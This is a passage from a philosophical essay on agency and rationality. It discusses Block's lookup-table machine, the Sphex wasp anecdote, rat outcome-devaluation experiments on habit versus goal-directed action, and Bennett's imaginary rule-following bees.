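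Changes in an animal's condition can also make its sensible choices look inconsistent. A bird that has just eaten may reasonably prefer a safe meal to a large one, then reverse that preference when it is starving. An experimenter who ignored its hunger would record the two preferences as contradictory.

The woman who noticed that her two beliefs about her passport conflicted was rational in the third sense. The oatmeal experiment gives no evidence that the mould ever is, and a system can be rational by design, as the warehouse robot is, without being rational in the third sense. So the dispute about self-correction is partly about whether agency requires something like the third kind of rationality, or whether the first two are enough when the behaviour is sufficiently rich.

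The mould's behaviour is richer than its choices of oatmeal suggest. In an experiment that Beekman and Latty describe, researchers let moulds crawl along a narrow lane in warm, humid air, and three times, at regular intervals, made the air cool and dry for ten minutes. Afterwards the moulds slowed down when the next cold spell was due, although none came. If that counts as expecting cold, the moulds had a false expectation, which is a start towards having beliefs. But in one proposed explanation, which is purely physical, pressure inside the mould turns some of its gel into liquid and opens channels that take time to close, so the way the fluid flows depends on what has happened before. It remains open whether such a mechanism rules out belief or is simply how a mould does what animals do with neurons.

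### Ned Block's machine

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that an unfamiliar mechanism is no reason by itself to deny that something thinks. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as intelligently as we do. If psychologists discovered that Martian minds work very differently from ours, he says, it would be chauvinism to conclude that Martians aren't intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason. But he thinks some mechanisms do rule out intelligence, and he describes one.

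Block's machine is built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, only a finite number of sequences of sentences can be typed in that time. A huge team of programmers goes through them all and keeps every sequence that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers give the second speaker a personality and history, such as those of Block's Aunt Bertha.

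The machine itself does very little. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up. A version that needs less storage uses a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

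The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Its actual and potential conversational behaviour is the same as an intelligent speaker's, so whatever it lacks must lie in how it produces that behaviour. Block extends the argument to action. If a robot's sensors distinguish only a finite number of stimuli, as a camera with a fixed number of black or white dots does, programmers could in principle list every sequence of stimuli in a given period and store a suitable movement for each.

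This is a problem for the tests that the table-top robot passed. Moving the cylinder showed that the robot's behaviour held up when circumstances changed, but the lookup table would pass that test too, because it has an entry for every change of circumstances. It would also pass the comparison of descriptions that Orseau and colleagues propose. A direct description of the machine would have to include the whole table, whereas "it answers as Aunt Bertha would" is short, so the comparison would strongly favour treating the machine as an agent. If Block is right about the machine, a simple interpretation that works in every circumstance is not enough for agency, and the behaviour must also have the right kind of inner causes.

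### How large the table would be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the thing. Block considers a rough estimate on which there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of possible sequences is then

(10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup>

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version is smaller but still hopeless. Suppose the judge speaks 50 times and has only 40 possible remarks to choose from each time. The tree needs 40<sup>50</sup> final branches, or about 10<sup>80</sup>, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

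Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. That seems right, but behaviour can still be good evidence of thought even if thought doesn't consist in behaviour. If no real system could hold the table, then a real system that talks sensibly for an hour about anything the judge likes must be producing its replies in some other way.

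Behaviour is stronger evidence of thought when there is more of it to explain. Pettit's robot could run on a lookup table. Dividing a table-top one metre square into one-centimetre squares, and recording the fallen cylinder's direction in ten-degree steps, gives 10,000 × 36 = 360,000 situations. A cheap memory chip could store a movement for each. An observer watching the robot right cylinders couldn't tell this version from one that calculates its movements. The impossibility of Aunt Bertha's table therefore supports inferring thought from behaviour in people, but not in the simple systems whose agency is most in doubt.

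Real systems might also fool us without a complete table. Block suggests combining a fairly small tree with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might ask what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Since people get bored and lose track of the conversation too, such a hybrid might eventually do about as well as an average person.

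Dennett proposed a different repair in response to an early version of Block's paper in 1978. He would count sensible replies as intelligence only if the system produced them without its search growing exponentially as the conversation got longer. Block points out that this concedes his main point, because it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is unclear. If the system only has to delay exponential growth for long enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify. If it has to avoid exponential growth altogether, humans might not qualify, since our methods may work only because our tasks are short.

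### Whose intelligence, and which inner causes?

Block says all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of the pun in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until someone notices the copying.

Block's argument doesn't rule out the robots of the previous cases just because they also owe their success to an engineer. It depends on what the engineer put into the machine. Block says that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents produced it. He adds that the lookup table would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. The programmers explain why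 the table seems intelligent, but it is unintelligent because it only searches and copies.

Block doesn't say what kind of inner organisation is required. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem-solving, and he wishes he could say more. He argues that if a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. This is a fair defence of his negative conclusion, but it leaves anyone who wants a criterion of agency with only the requirement that there be some suitable inner organisation. That organisation might have to include self-correction, or learning might be enough. The argument gives no reason to prefer either answer, so it doesn't directly support the strong claim.

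Some philosophers reject even the negative conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. On that view, Block's example gives us no reason to look inside the machine. But the observer would then need to describe behaviour in a way that distinguishes the machine from a person, even though both type the same words in the same circumstances.

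### Stored apologies

Block's original machine already contains conversations in which Aunt Bertha corrects herself, because admitting a mistake is often a sensible thing to say. For example, she might say that she is an only child and later mention her sister Margaret. When the judge points out the contradiction, she replies, "You're right, I should have said sister-in-law. I've called her my sister for forty years." The programmers could also include conversations in which she notices the mistake before the judge does.

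This shouldn't change the verdict. The programmers invented the mistake and the correction together, and the machine looked up the correction just as it looks up a remark about the weather, without detecting a conflict between two beliefs. The correction even depends on the contradiction in the right way, since if Bertha had never claimed to be an only child, the machine would have reached a different part of the table and typed something else. So showing that a system retracts what it said when, and only when, it has contradicted itself isn't enough to establish self-correction. Anyone who says that agency requires self-correction must mean a particular kind of inner process, and has to specify it.

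A fault that the programmers didn't plan might help. Suppose damage to the tape changes one of Bertha's lines in the finished table from "Margaret is my sister" to "I never had a sister". The judge asks who Margaret is, then. The programmers wrote the reply for a conversation in which Bertha had just said that Margaret was her sister, so the machine types, "My sister, as I told you." Nothing in the machine compares one sentence with another, so it can't detect the contradiction. A woman who had misspoken might not notice it either. But if she did, she would be using the same ability she used to find the conflict between her beliefs about the passport, and nobody would have had to prepare her for this particular slip.

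## A digger wasp and a rat at a lever

If Block is right that sensible behaviour can have the wrong kind of inner cause, there may be living examples as well as imaginary machines. Since the 1960s the most popular candidate has been *Sphex*, a digger wasp. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside briefly, apparently to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. But if someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the usual account, an experimenter moved the cricket forty times, and the wasp never pulled it straight in.

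The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in *The Machinery of the Brain* (1963) and compared the wasp's behaviour to a set of computer subroutines. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in a magazine column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical. Dennett had been using the example since 1973, and in *Elbow Room* (1984) he considered whether people might be sphexish too, only less obviously. On this reading, behaviour that seems sensible may be a fixed routine, and we find out by changing the circumstances that the routine suits.

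Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, followed the anecdote back to its source and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start.

### What Fabre and later observers saw

Jean-Henri Fabre, a French naturalist, invented the experiment and published it in 1879. He did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and the other wasps he tried in that colony were just as persistent. He then tried a second colony of the same species some distance away. After two or three rounds of the routine, a wasp there took the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and sooner or later her neighbours did the same. The next day, in another place, the wasps repeated the routine every time he moved the cricket. Fabre treated the flexible wasps as exceptions without giving a reason, but as Keijzer notes, this suited his view that insects act from instinct and can't reason.

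George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists, tried the experiment on a related species that hunts grasshoppers. Their wasp dragged the grasshopper straight in on the fifth occasion, and on a later day she did so after repeating the routine seven times. *The Science of Life* (1931), the popular book where Wooldridge seems to have found the story, describes the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge reported only Fabre's result and didn't name him, which made the story hard to check.

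Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic version in 1985. She tested 31 wasps and moved each one's prey to as many as 15 places, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was useful to the wasps, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow when a wasp pulls it in backwards.

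In 1959, Walter Teschner had suggested another use for the visit: it lets some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow, so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. To skip the visit, they would have to learn to turn round outside. He also watched a wasp that had dug her burrow on a steep slope. Six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning. On the seventh attempt she dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned.

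So the usual story is wrong about real wasps, many of which escape from the loop. But escaping doesn't show that a wasp has understood the situation, since the cricket at the entrance may trigger the visit less strongly each time. Repeating the visit doesn't show that she is a mere mechanism either, since a careful person who is called away while locking up may also check the back door again each time she returns. Counting repetitions can't show why a wasp repeats the visit or stops, just as counting an ape's second looks can't show why it looks again.

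Keijzer suggests that the story may be so persuasive because the wasp stops looking like an agent when the experimenter can make her do the same thing again and again. In a study by Barrett and Johnson (2003), displays that usually gave people an impression of living things stopped doing so when people controlled the displays themselves. But the experimenter's control would be a poor reason to deny that the wasp is an agent. A swindler can lead his victim through the same steps many times, and the victim still acts on her beliefs and desires.

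Dennett's general point still holds, because it depends only on a creature like the one Wooldridge described being possible. The wasp in the story, which would go on checking for ever, is still a useful case even if few real wasps are like it.

### Causes and guidance

Donald Davidson gave the best-known account of what the wasp in the story might lack. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), he argued that someone acts for a reason when a desire and a belief cause their action. Suppose a man wants to read and also wants to wake his brother, and he switches on the light, knowing it will help him do both. If he did it only to read, then wanting to wake his brother also gave him a reason to switch it on, but he didn't act on that reason. For Davidson, this is because only the desire to read caused the action.

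Causation alone isn't enough, as Davidson showed ten years later with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen and the other man falls. A desire and a fitting belief caused the movement, yet he didn't let go intentionally. The belief and the desire must therefore cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying exactly what that way is.

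In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that this approach wrongly focuses on what happened before the movement instead of whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening. When a spider walks, it moves its legs. If a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the spider isn't the one moving them. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver who coasts downhill, happy with his speed and direction, may not touch the controls at all, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to brake or steer. The climber had lost that kind of control over his hands.

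Frankfurt's account leaves unclear what counts as the agent's own guidance. When the light fades, a mechanism in the eye adjusts the pupil, but the person doesn't. In *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), Tyler Burge proposed asking whether the whole organism produces the behaviour through its central capacities for coordinating itself. A single-celled paramecium swims by beating its many tiny hairs together, and Burge counts this as "primitive agency". Digestion doesn't qualify because only one part of the organism does it. Primitive agency requires no beliefs and, on Burge's view, not even perception.

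The wasp in the story easily meets these conditions. She finds the cricket in its new position and hauls it back, adjusting her movements as she goes. She is an agent in Burge's sense, and would still be one after four hundred repetitions. But an intentional agent acts to get what it wants based on what it believes, and a paramecium can swim without doing that. To find out whether an animal acts this way, we need evidence that a belief and a desire produce its behavior.

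### How to test for a belief and a desire

That evidence is hard to get because beliefs and desires affect behaviour only in combination. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. A dog that trots to the back door may want to go out and think the door is open, or it may want its dinner and think the food is there.

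The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a way round this in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), which they defended five years later in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. The experimenter changes either the animal's supposed desire or its supposed belief and leaves the other alone. If the animal acts from a desire for some outcome, it should act less when the outcome loses its value. If it acts from a belief that the act produces the outcome, it should act less when the act stops producing it. An action that fails either test doesn't warrant an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires unless better evidence turns up.

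The causal link between a rat's pressing a lever and getting a pellet can be measured by the difference that pressing makes:

Δ*P* = *P*(pellet | press) − *P*(pellet | no press)

Suppose a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 in any second in which the rat presses, and never otherwise. Then Δ*P* is 0.05. The experimenter now adds free pellets, so that one also arrives with probability 0.05 in any second without a press. Pellets follow presses as often as before, but pressing no longer makes a difference, so Δ*P* is 0. A rat that just repeated whatever came before food would have no reason to stop. In a similar experiment that L. J. Hammond published in 1980, rats pressed less once pressing no longer made a difference.

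### Two foods and an illness

The classic test for desire comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They ran it as follows.

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food for free, whatever they did.
2. Adams and Dickinson then gave the rats an aversion to one of the foods. For the experimental group it was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. The method was to follow a meal of the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill.
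3. The rats went back to the lever, which now produced nothing.

The rats averse to the food they had earned pressed less than the rats averse to the free food. The two psychologists found this in both of their experiments, one in which the rats received the two foods on separate days and one in which the foods alternated within each session.

The last step matters most because, if pressing had still produced the food, the rats could have discovered at the lever that pressing now led to something nasty, and pressed less for that reason. Since the lever produced nothing, they had to rely on what they already knew. Pressing had never made them ill. They had learned in one place that pressing brought this food, and separately that the food was bad, and their behaviour combined the two. Illness itself didn't put them off pressing, since the control rats had been ill too, and later tests confirmed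 that the aversions in the two groups were about equally strong.

An older theory, from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, predicts a different result. He proposed that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. The food would then have only strengthened the habit of pressing, so a rat that had come to hate the food would press as much as any other.

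The effect doesn't depend on nausea. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had trained for a limited time could drink as much as they wanted for 45 minutes before the test. They pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on a different one.

The rat might still be avoiding the lever only because it reminds the rat of food that now disgusts it, not because the rat connects pressing with the food. Dickinson and three colleagues tested this in 1996 with a single pole that rats could push to either side, each direction producing a different food. After one food had lost its value, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had produced it. Disgust at the pole couldn't explain the difference, because they pushed the same pole in both directions.

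### Chicks that couldn't walk away

Some behaviour looks as purposeful as lever pressing but fails the test for belief. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in what he called a looking-glass world. When a chick walked towards a bowl of food, the bowl moved away at twice the chick's speed, and when the chick walked away, the bowl followed it twice as fast. A chick could get the food only by walking away from it. The chicks didn't learn to do this and kept running after the bowl.

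Heyes and Dickinson take this as evidence that a chick's approach to food isn't based on a belief that approaching will get it there. That belief would have been false in the looking-glass world, and the chick had every chance to find that out. Nobody would notice this under ordinary conditions, because walking towards food nearly always works. The chick resembles the thermostat wired to an air conditioner, which keeps sending a signal that now has the opposite effect.

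Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, a philosopher and a biologist, objected that the chicks might have had the belief and kept it. They still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which was perhaps enough to persuade them that approaching worked. Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming. It pecked at the signal, as pigeons do. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. After a while the signal no longer predicted food, and the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

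The free meals the pigeon received when it held back started it pecking again. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, those meals should have weakened the belief. This is a good reply for the pigeon but a weaker one for the chicks, unless they too sometimes gave up the chase and resumed it because holding back had worked.

The conclusion in each case applies only to one piece of behaviour, not to the whole animal. A chick might run after food without any belief about running and still do other things because of what it believes. Similarly, a man who snatches his hand off a hot pan isn't acting on a belief about burns, even though he has beliefs about them.

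### Pressing from habit

Even a rat's lever pressing can become independent of what the rat wants. Adams (1982) gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making the food repellent to half of each group. After 100 presses, the rats that had come to dislike the food pressed less than those that hadn't. After 500, they pressed just as much, even though they would refuse to eat the pellets.

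Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed action and the second kind habit. The usual explanation is that the moderately trained rat has linked the press with the pellet, so the pellet's current value affects what the rat does. Long practice adds a direct link between the situation and the press, which can produce the press without involving the pellet. Thorndike's theory describes this direct link quite well.

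Simple arithmetic shows why the two react differently. Suppose a press brings a pellet with probability 0.05 and the rat values a pellet at 10. A system that calculates the value of pressing from its likely result gets 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. After the illness the pellet is worth −10, so the same calculation gives −0.5, and the rat should stop. A habit works more like a single stored number, built up from what pressing has earned in the past. That number is still 0.5 after the illness, because nothing has happened at the lever to change it. The stored number takes little computation to use, but it will be out of date until the rat has pressed many more times.

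Theories of action disagree about the overtrained rat. It guides its paws to the lever, so it is acting by Frankfurt's standard, and it is certainly a primitive agent. But it has no desire for the pellet, so such a desire can't be causing it to press. Something similar happens to people. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) recalls driving towards his laboratory one day before realising that it was Sunday and that he had set out for the grocery store. He was steering, braking and watching the road, though he wanted to go somewhere else.

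Long practice does not necessarily turn a rat into something like the wasp of the story. Bouton and his colleagues found that the amount of practice matters less than Adams's result suggests. Rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses, but in one experiment their pressing was still goal-directed after about 1,054. Those rats could earn food only during a 30-second tone, and about half the tones passed without any. When every tone brought food, a habit formed. Bouton thinks that a rat stops attending to what it is doing once the reward is predictable. The rate of reward may also matter. In the first experiment of *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats kept responding to the food's value when a lever delivered food about every 90 seconds, but not when it did so about every 15 seconds. However, the 15-second schedule also gave them more food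 overall.

Habits can also give way to goal-directed action again. Overtrained rats pressed less for the food they disliked after half an hour of unexpected access to a different food just before the test, or after being moved to a different box. These experiments count strongly against one recent model of habit, which assumes that habit erases what the animal knew about the results of its actions. A rat acting from habit evidently still has the information that pressing brings the pellet but isn't using it.

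In that respect the rat is rather like the woman who had two beliefs about her passport and never considered them together. But she corrected herself because she noticed that her beliefs conflicted, while the rat changes because of a surprising meal or an unfamiliar box, neither of which has anything to do with the fact that it has been working for food it doesn't want.

Researchers have had more trouble producing habits in people. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that people who had practised a simple response for longer were less affected when the reward lost its value. *The evaluation of devaluation* lists several failed attempts to repeat this result, and its own attempt, which used money instead of food, also found no effect of longer training. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* therefore overstates the human evidence when it describes the effect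 as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that many apparent habits came from weak devaluation. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps may still want another one, in which case it is sensible for her to keep pressing the key.

Changing the causal link hasn't produced better evidence. In the three experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, people practised pressing a key for rewards over three days, after which pressing made a reward less likely. They cut back on pressing as much as people who had practised less. Three days in a laboratory may be too little to form a habit, or the habit may have formed and something in the procedure switched it off, as Bouton suggests about earlier failures. Either way, the distinction between habit and goal-directed action has much better support in rats than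 in people.

### Beliefs or associations?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the rat has beliefs. Bouton describes the rat's knowledge as an association between a response and an outcome, which is a link along which activity in one part of the brain spreads to another. Such a link can be strong or weak, but it can't be true or false the way a belief can. The arithmetic above strengthens the objection, because a programmer could write it in two lines. If combining a probability with a value is enough for having a belief and a desire, very simple programs have both.

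Heyes and Dickinson's best answer is that the two states combine according to what they are about. The rat is averse to one pellet and not the other, and this aversion affects only the press that produced that pellet. An association that reliably does this has the role in causing action that Davidson gave to beliefs, whatever it is made of. That doesn't prove that the association is a belief, but a sceptic has to say what else a belief must do.

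He might say that a belief has to express a proposition, the kind of thing a sentence states. According to Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, this is the widely shared view, and philosophers who hold it still disagree about whether animals without language can have such states. Hurley thinks the debate starts from the wrong kind of reason. Philosophers tend to treat reasons for belief as fundamental, and then find that animals lack the concepts those reasons require. If reasons for acting are fundamental instead, an animal might have a reason to press a lever without having the concepts to state it.

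There may also be cases in between. *Two kinds of purposive action* argues that no single model fits every case and that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. On the standard view it describes, an association explains a mere response, while a purposive action needs an explanation that shows why it made sense to the agent. The moderately trained rat looks like a good candidate for a simpler kind of purposive action. It acts for the sake of the pellet, and would stop if it didn't want the pellet, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it weighs up reasons.

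### Is the test too strict?

Allen and Bekoff criticized the test from the opposite direction, arguing that a state can have content without leading to rational action. A woman who blushes because she believes she has called her new boss by the wrong name isn't blushing to achieve anything, and she would still blush if doing so were useless or harmful. An animal's beliefs might show up in similar ways. A bird hunting for camouflaged moths may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee may have a map of the area around its hive.

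Heyes and Dickinson accept that this is possible, but they ask how anyone would know. We can attribute the woman's blush to a belief because we have other evidence of what she believes. Something in a bee's head plainly guides it home, but the test was supposed to settle whether that something represents the landscape to the bee or only looks like a map to the biologist. They also reject any appeal to how well the behaviour suits the animal's life. Evolution will have made most behaviour look rational in natural surroundings, so experimenters have to look at what happens when the surroundings change. Fabre did this when he moved the cricket. Brockmann explains why the visit is useful, and so why evolution favoured it, but that doesn't show what the wasp believes.

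Without some such test, they add, it becomes too easy to find minds everywhere, since we could say that even a sunflower turning towards the light wants the sun. This is a fair reason to have a strict test, but a weaker reason to trust every negative result. Heyes and Dickinson admit that an animal may fail because the experimenter changed the wrong thing. For example, thirsty rats work harder for sugar water than for dry pellets only if they have already tried both while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this might conclude that the rats' pressing had nothing to do with what they wanted.

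Real digger wasps may also deserve a better test than they have had. In the 1930s the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends studied a species that looks after several burrows at once and feeds its young over several days. He made plaster nests so that he could change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found when she inspected a nest affected how many caterpillars she brought there for the rest of that day and even the next. This is more impressive than anything in the story. It could mean that she remembers what each nest needs and acts on it, or that seeing a well-stocked nest simply makes her hunt less. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether she still responds sensibly when bringing caterpillars no longer has its usual effect.

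### Tasting the food again

The moderately trained rat, unlike the wasp in the story, can combine what it knows about the result of its action with how much it now values that result. If that wasp wanted the cricket in the burrow and believed that pulling would get it there, she would pull it in. The rat does the equivalent in a situation that neither evolution nor its training had prepared it for.

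It doesn't follow that the rat ever examines its own attitudes, and one line of research suggests that it may be surprisingly bad at updating them. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), 16 thirsty rats had to do two things in order, such as pull a chain and then press a lever, to get a sugar solution. Straight after their only session with the sugar, half the rats had an injection that made them ill. The other half had it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats injected straight away did the second action less than the others, but did the first action just as much.

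In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half of them could then taste the sugar again before the test. Those rats did cut back on the first action. It seems that the illness alone had not changed what the rats were working for when they began the sequence, and that they had to taste the sugar again and find it nasty. Balleine and his colleagues think the second action is more sensitive because it comes so close to the food that the expectation of food affects it directly.

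Robert Rescorla questioned whether the extra taste is necessary, because his rats pressed the lever less after a single illness without it. Balleine and colleagues reply that Rescorla's rats could reach the food without first pushing a flap, which would have put their pressing closer to the food in the chain of actions. Their own experiment supports this explanation, because the order of the two actions made the difference and each action came first for half of the rats.

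A person in the same position could change course without tasting the food again. She might remember that the prawns made her ill last week, realise that she is queuing for more, and leave. She would have noticed that her action conflicted with something she already knew. The rat corrects its desire only by tasting the sugar again, which is the same general kind of error correction as the deer's second look. It pursues outcomes because it wants them and changes course when they turn out badly, but it never has to detect a fault in its own thinking. Anyone who still holds that self-correction is necessary for intentional agency must therefore deny that the rat has beliefs and desires.

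## Bees and a dog: whether thought requires a grasp of error

Some philosophers believe that an animal that can't recognise a mistake may behave very regularly but doesn't think. Jonathan Bennett, whose unity condition excluded the thermostat, explored the difference between regularity and thought in his first book, *Rationality* (1964). He asked how honeybees would have to change before we could call them rational.

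### Bennett's bees

A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and dances. She runs in a straight line, waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the longer she waggles, the farther away the food is. Bees that follow the dance fly to roughly the right place. Karl von Frisch, the Austrian biologist who decoded the dance, described it as a language.

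Bennett took bees to be clearly not rational, and he wanted to say exactly what they lacked. Dennett describes his method in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*. Bennett used "rationality" to mean whatever sets humans sharply apart from other known species in intellectual capacity, which is different from meeting Pettit's three standards. He started with bees and added abilities one at a time, rather than starting with human speech and asking what he could remove from it.

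Real bees' dances follow a pattern that von Frisch could write down as a rule, but Bennett held that the bees themselves don't have this rule: "Apian dances are regular; human talk is rule-guided." He makes the following additions to his imaginary bees.

1. The bees can break the rule. Bennett thinks that no creature has a rule unless it is able to break it.
2. Other bees respond to breaches. They have a special performance, which Bennett calls denial behaviour, and a bee goes through it if and only if it has just seen a dance, or a flight after a dance, that it knows to be in breach of the rules. For example, a dancer sends her followers north, and a bee that has just come from the clover in the south performs the denial.
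3. The bees can dance about the past and the future, and about danger as well as food. All the dances about danger share one feature and all the dances about the past share another, so a bee that knows the rules can combine them in a new dance about past danger at the lake.
4. The bees can challenge a denial. Otherwise one irresponsible bee could spend an afternoon denying everything and leave the whole hive with no reason to believe any dance. So Bennett adds another kind of denial, for when a bee gives a bad reason for a claim. To use it properly, a bee has to see that some ways of supporting a claim are good in every case, not just in this one.

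Bennett calls the bees rational only then. An ordinary bee can fly in a way that suits the food that is there now. The imaginary bees can also respond appropriately to a past event, or to a general truth that isn't in any one place.

Real bees do something that looks a little like denial. The biologist James Nieh reported in 2010 that when rivals attacked bees at a feeding place, the victims flew home and butted bees that were dancing to advertise that place, which made the dancers more likely to stop. This doesn't meet Bennett's condition, because the dances were accurate and the butting was a response to danger at the food, not to a breach of the rule for dancing.

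In *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, Bennett (1986) says he never believed that a creature without denials has no thoughts. The book began with his puzzlement about why an amoeba that oozes away from a drop of acid isn't saying, or at least showing that it thinks, that there is acid on that side. He concluded that beliefs about the past and general beliefs require language, and that a creature can't have either kind without the other. They might go together because, to work out that a fox was here last night, I need a general belief about what foxes leave behind, and I get general beliefs like that from past cases. Other beliefs don't require language. So Bennett's argument supports the modest claim that a grasp of reasons and errors marks off a special kind of thinker, and it leaves open whether an ordinary bee has beliefs about the clover in front of her.

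### Following a rule

Bennett's second addition gives the bees a way to treat a dance as wrong. The best-known reason to think this affects whether they have rules comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher asks a pupil to start at 0 and keep adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", so we can't tell from the regularity of his behaviour which rule he was following, or whether 1004 is a mistake. We can't tell from the pupil's own impression either, because if whatever seemed right to him were right, there would be no difference between following the rule and only thinking that he was.

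This seems to favour the view that a rule-follower must be able to recognise mistakes. But in 1954 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars identified a problem with requiring this for all rule-governed behaviour. If a child learned her first language by learning to obey its rules, she would first have to understand the rules, and so would need another language to state them in. Sellars concluded that there must be something between obeying a rule and merely happening to conform to it, and he also used the example of dancing bees. A bee makes each turn because it belongs to a pattern that helped her ancestors find food, although she has no idea of the pattern. A small child speaks correctly because adults who know the rules have corrected her, recognising her mistakes at first when she could not.

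Dennett makes a similar complaint about Bennett. He distinguishes doing something for a reason from having a reason for doing it. When a lion chases gazelles, some of them leap high into the air. Only a strong gazelle can do this and still escape, so the lion does better to chase another one. This explains why evolution favoured leaping, and in that sense it is the reason gazelles leap, but neither the gazelle nor the lion has to understand it. Dennett thinks Bennett missed such intermediate cases. He also thinks Bennett's strictness would imply that young children don't communicate, since they say thousands of things before they clearly have reasons for saying them.

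### Being able to go wrong

Bennett's first addition, that the bees can break the rule, is weaker than requiring them to recognise the breach. Many philosophers accept a similar requirement for all norms. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, holds that imperatives are for "beings who may follow them or not". A driver who keeps to the left on Route 66 breaks American traffic law, but the law is still in force, whereas a supposed law of gravity would be false if a piece of fruit fell faster than it allows.

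The same thought applies to the rule that we should take the means to our ends. If whatever a person does must be what she wanted most, nobody can break this rule, not even the commuter on the sofa, so it gives no guidance. *Against All Reason?* treats "possible violation" as a test that any such rule must pass. It argues that the versions of the rule that pass this test fail a second one, "reasonable expectation", so there may be no such norm.

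In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, Lavin (2004) distinguishes three readings of the claim that a norm applies only to someone who could violate it. The commuter can illustrate them.

- On the logical reading, there only has to be some kind of action that would violate the norm. "Catch the train or don't" fails, because nothing would violate it. "Take the means to your ends" passes, even for a commuter who couldn't possibly break it.
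- On the weak imperatival reading, the commuter herself must be able to violate the norm, but it doesn't matter why. It is enough that she could misread the timetable and leave too late.
- On the strong imperatival reading, she must be able to violate it through an error in acting that doesn't come from a false belief. She must be able to know that it is time to go, want nothing more than to catch the train, and still not get up.

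Lavin rejects the strong reading. In one argument, he imagines someone whose will has developed so well that she always acts correctly, and not by accident. On the strong reading, the norms of reason would not apply to her because she can't break them, and it seems odd that anyone could escape a norm by becoming perfect at following it. His other argument targets Korsgaard's own view that being an agent partly consists in being committed to certain principles. If being able to violate a principle were as much a part of agency as being able to follow it, agency would give us no reason to follow the principle rather than violate it.

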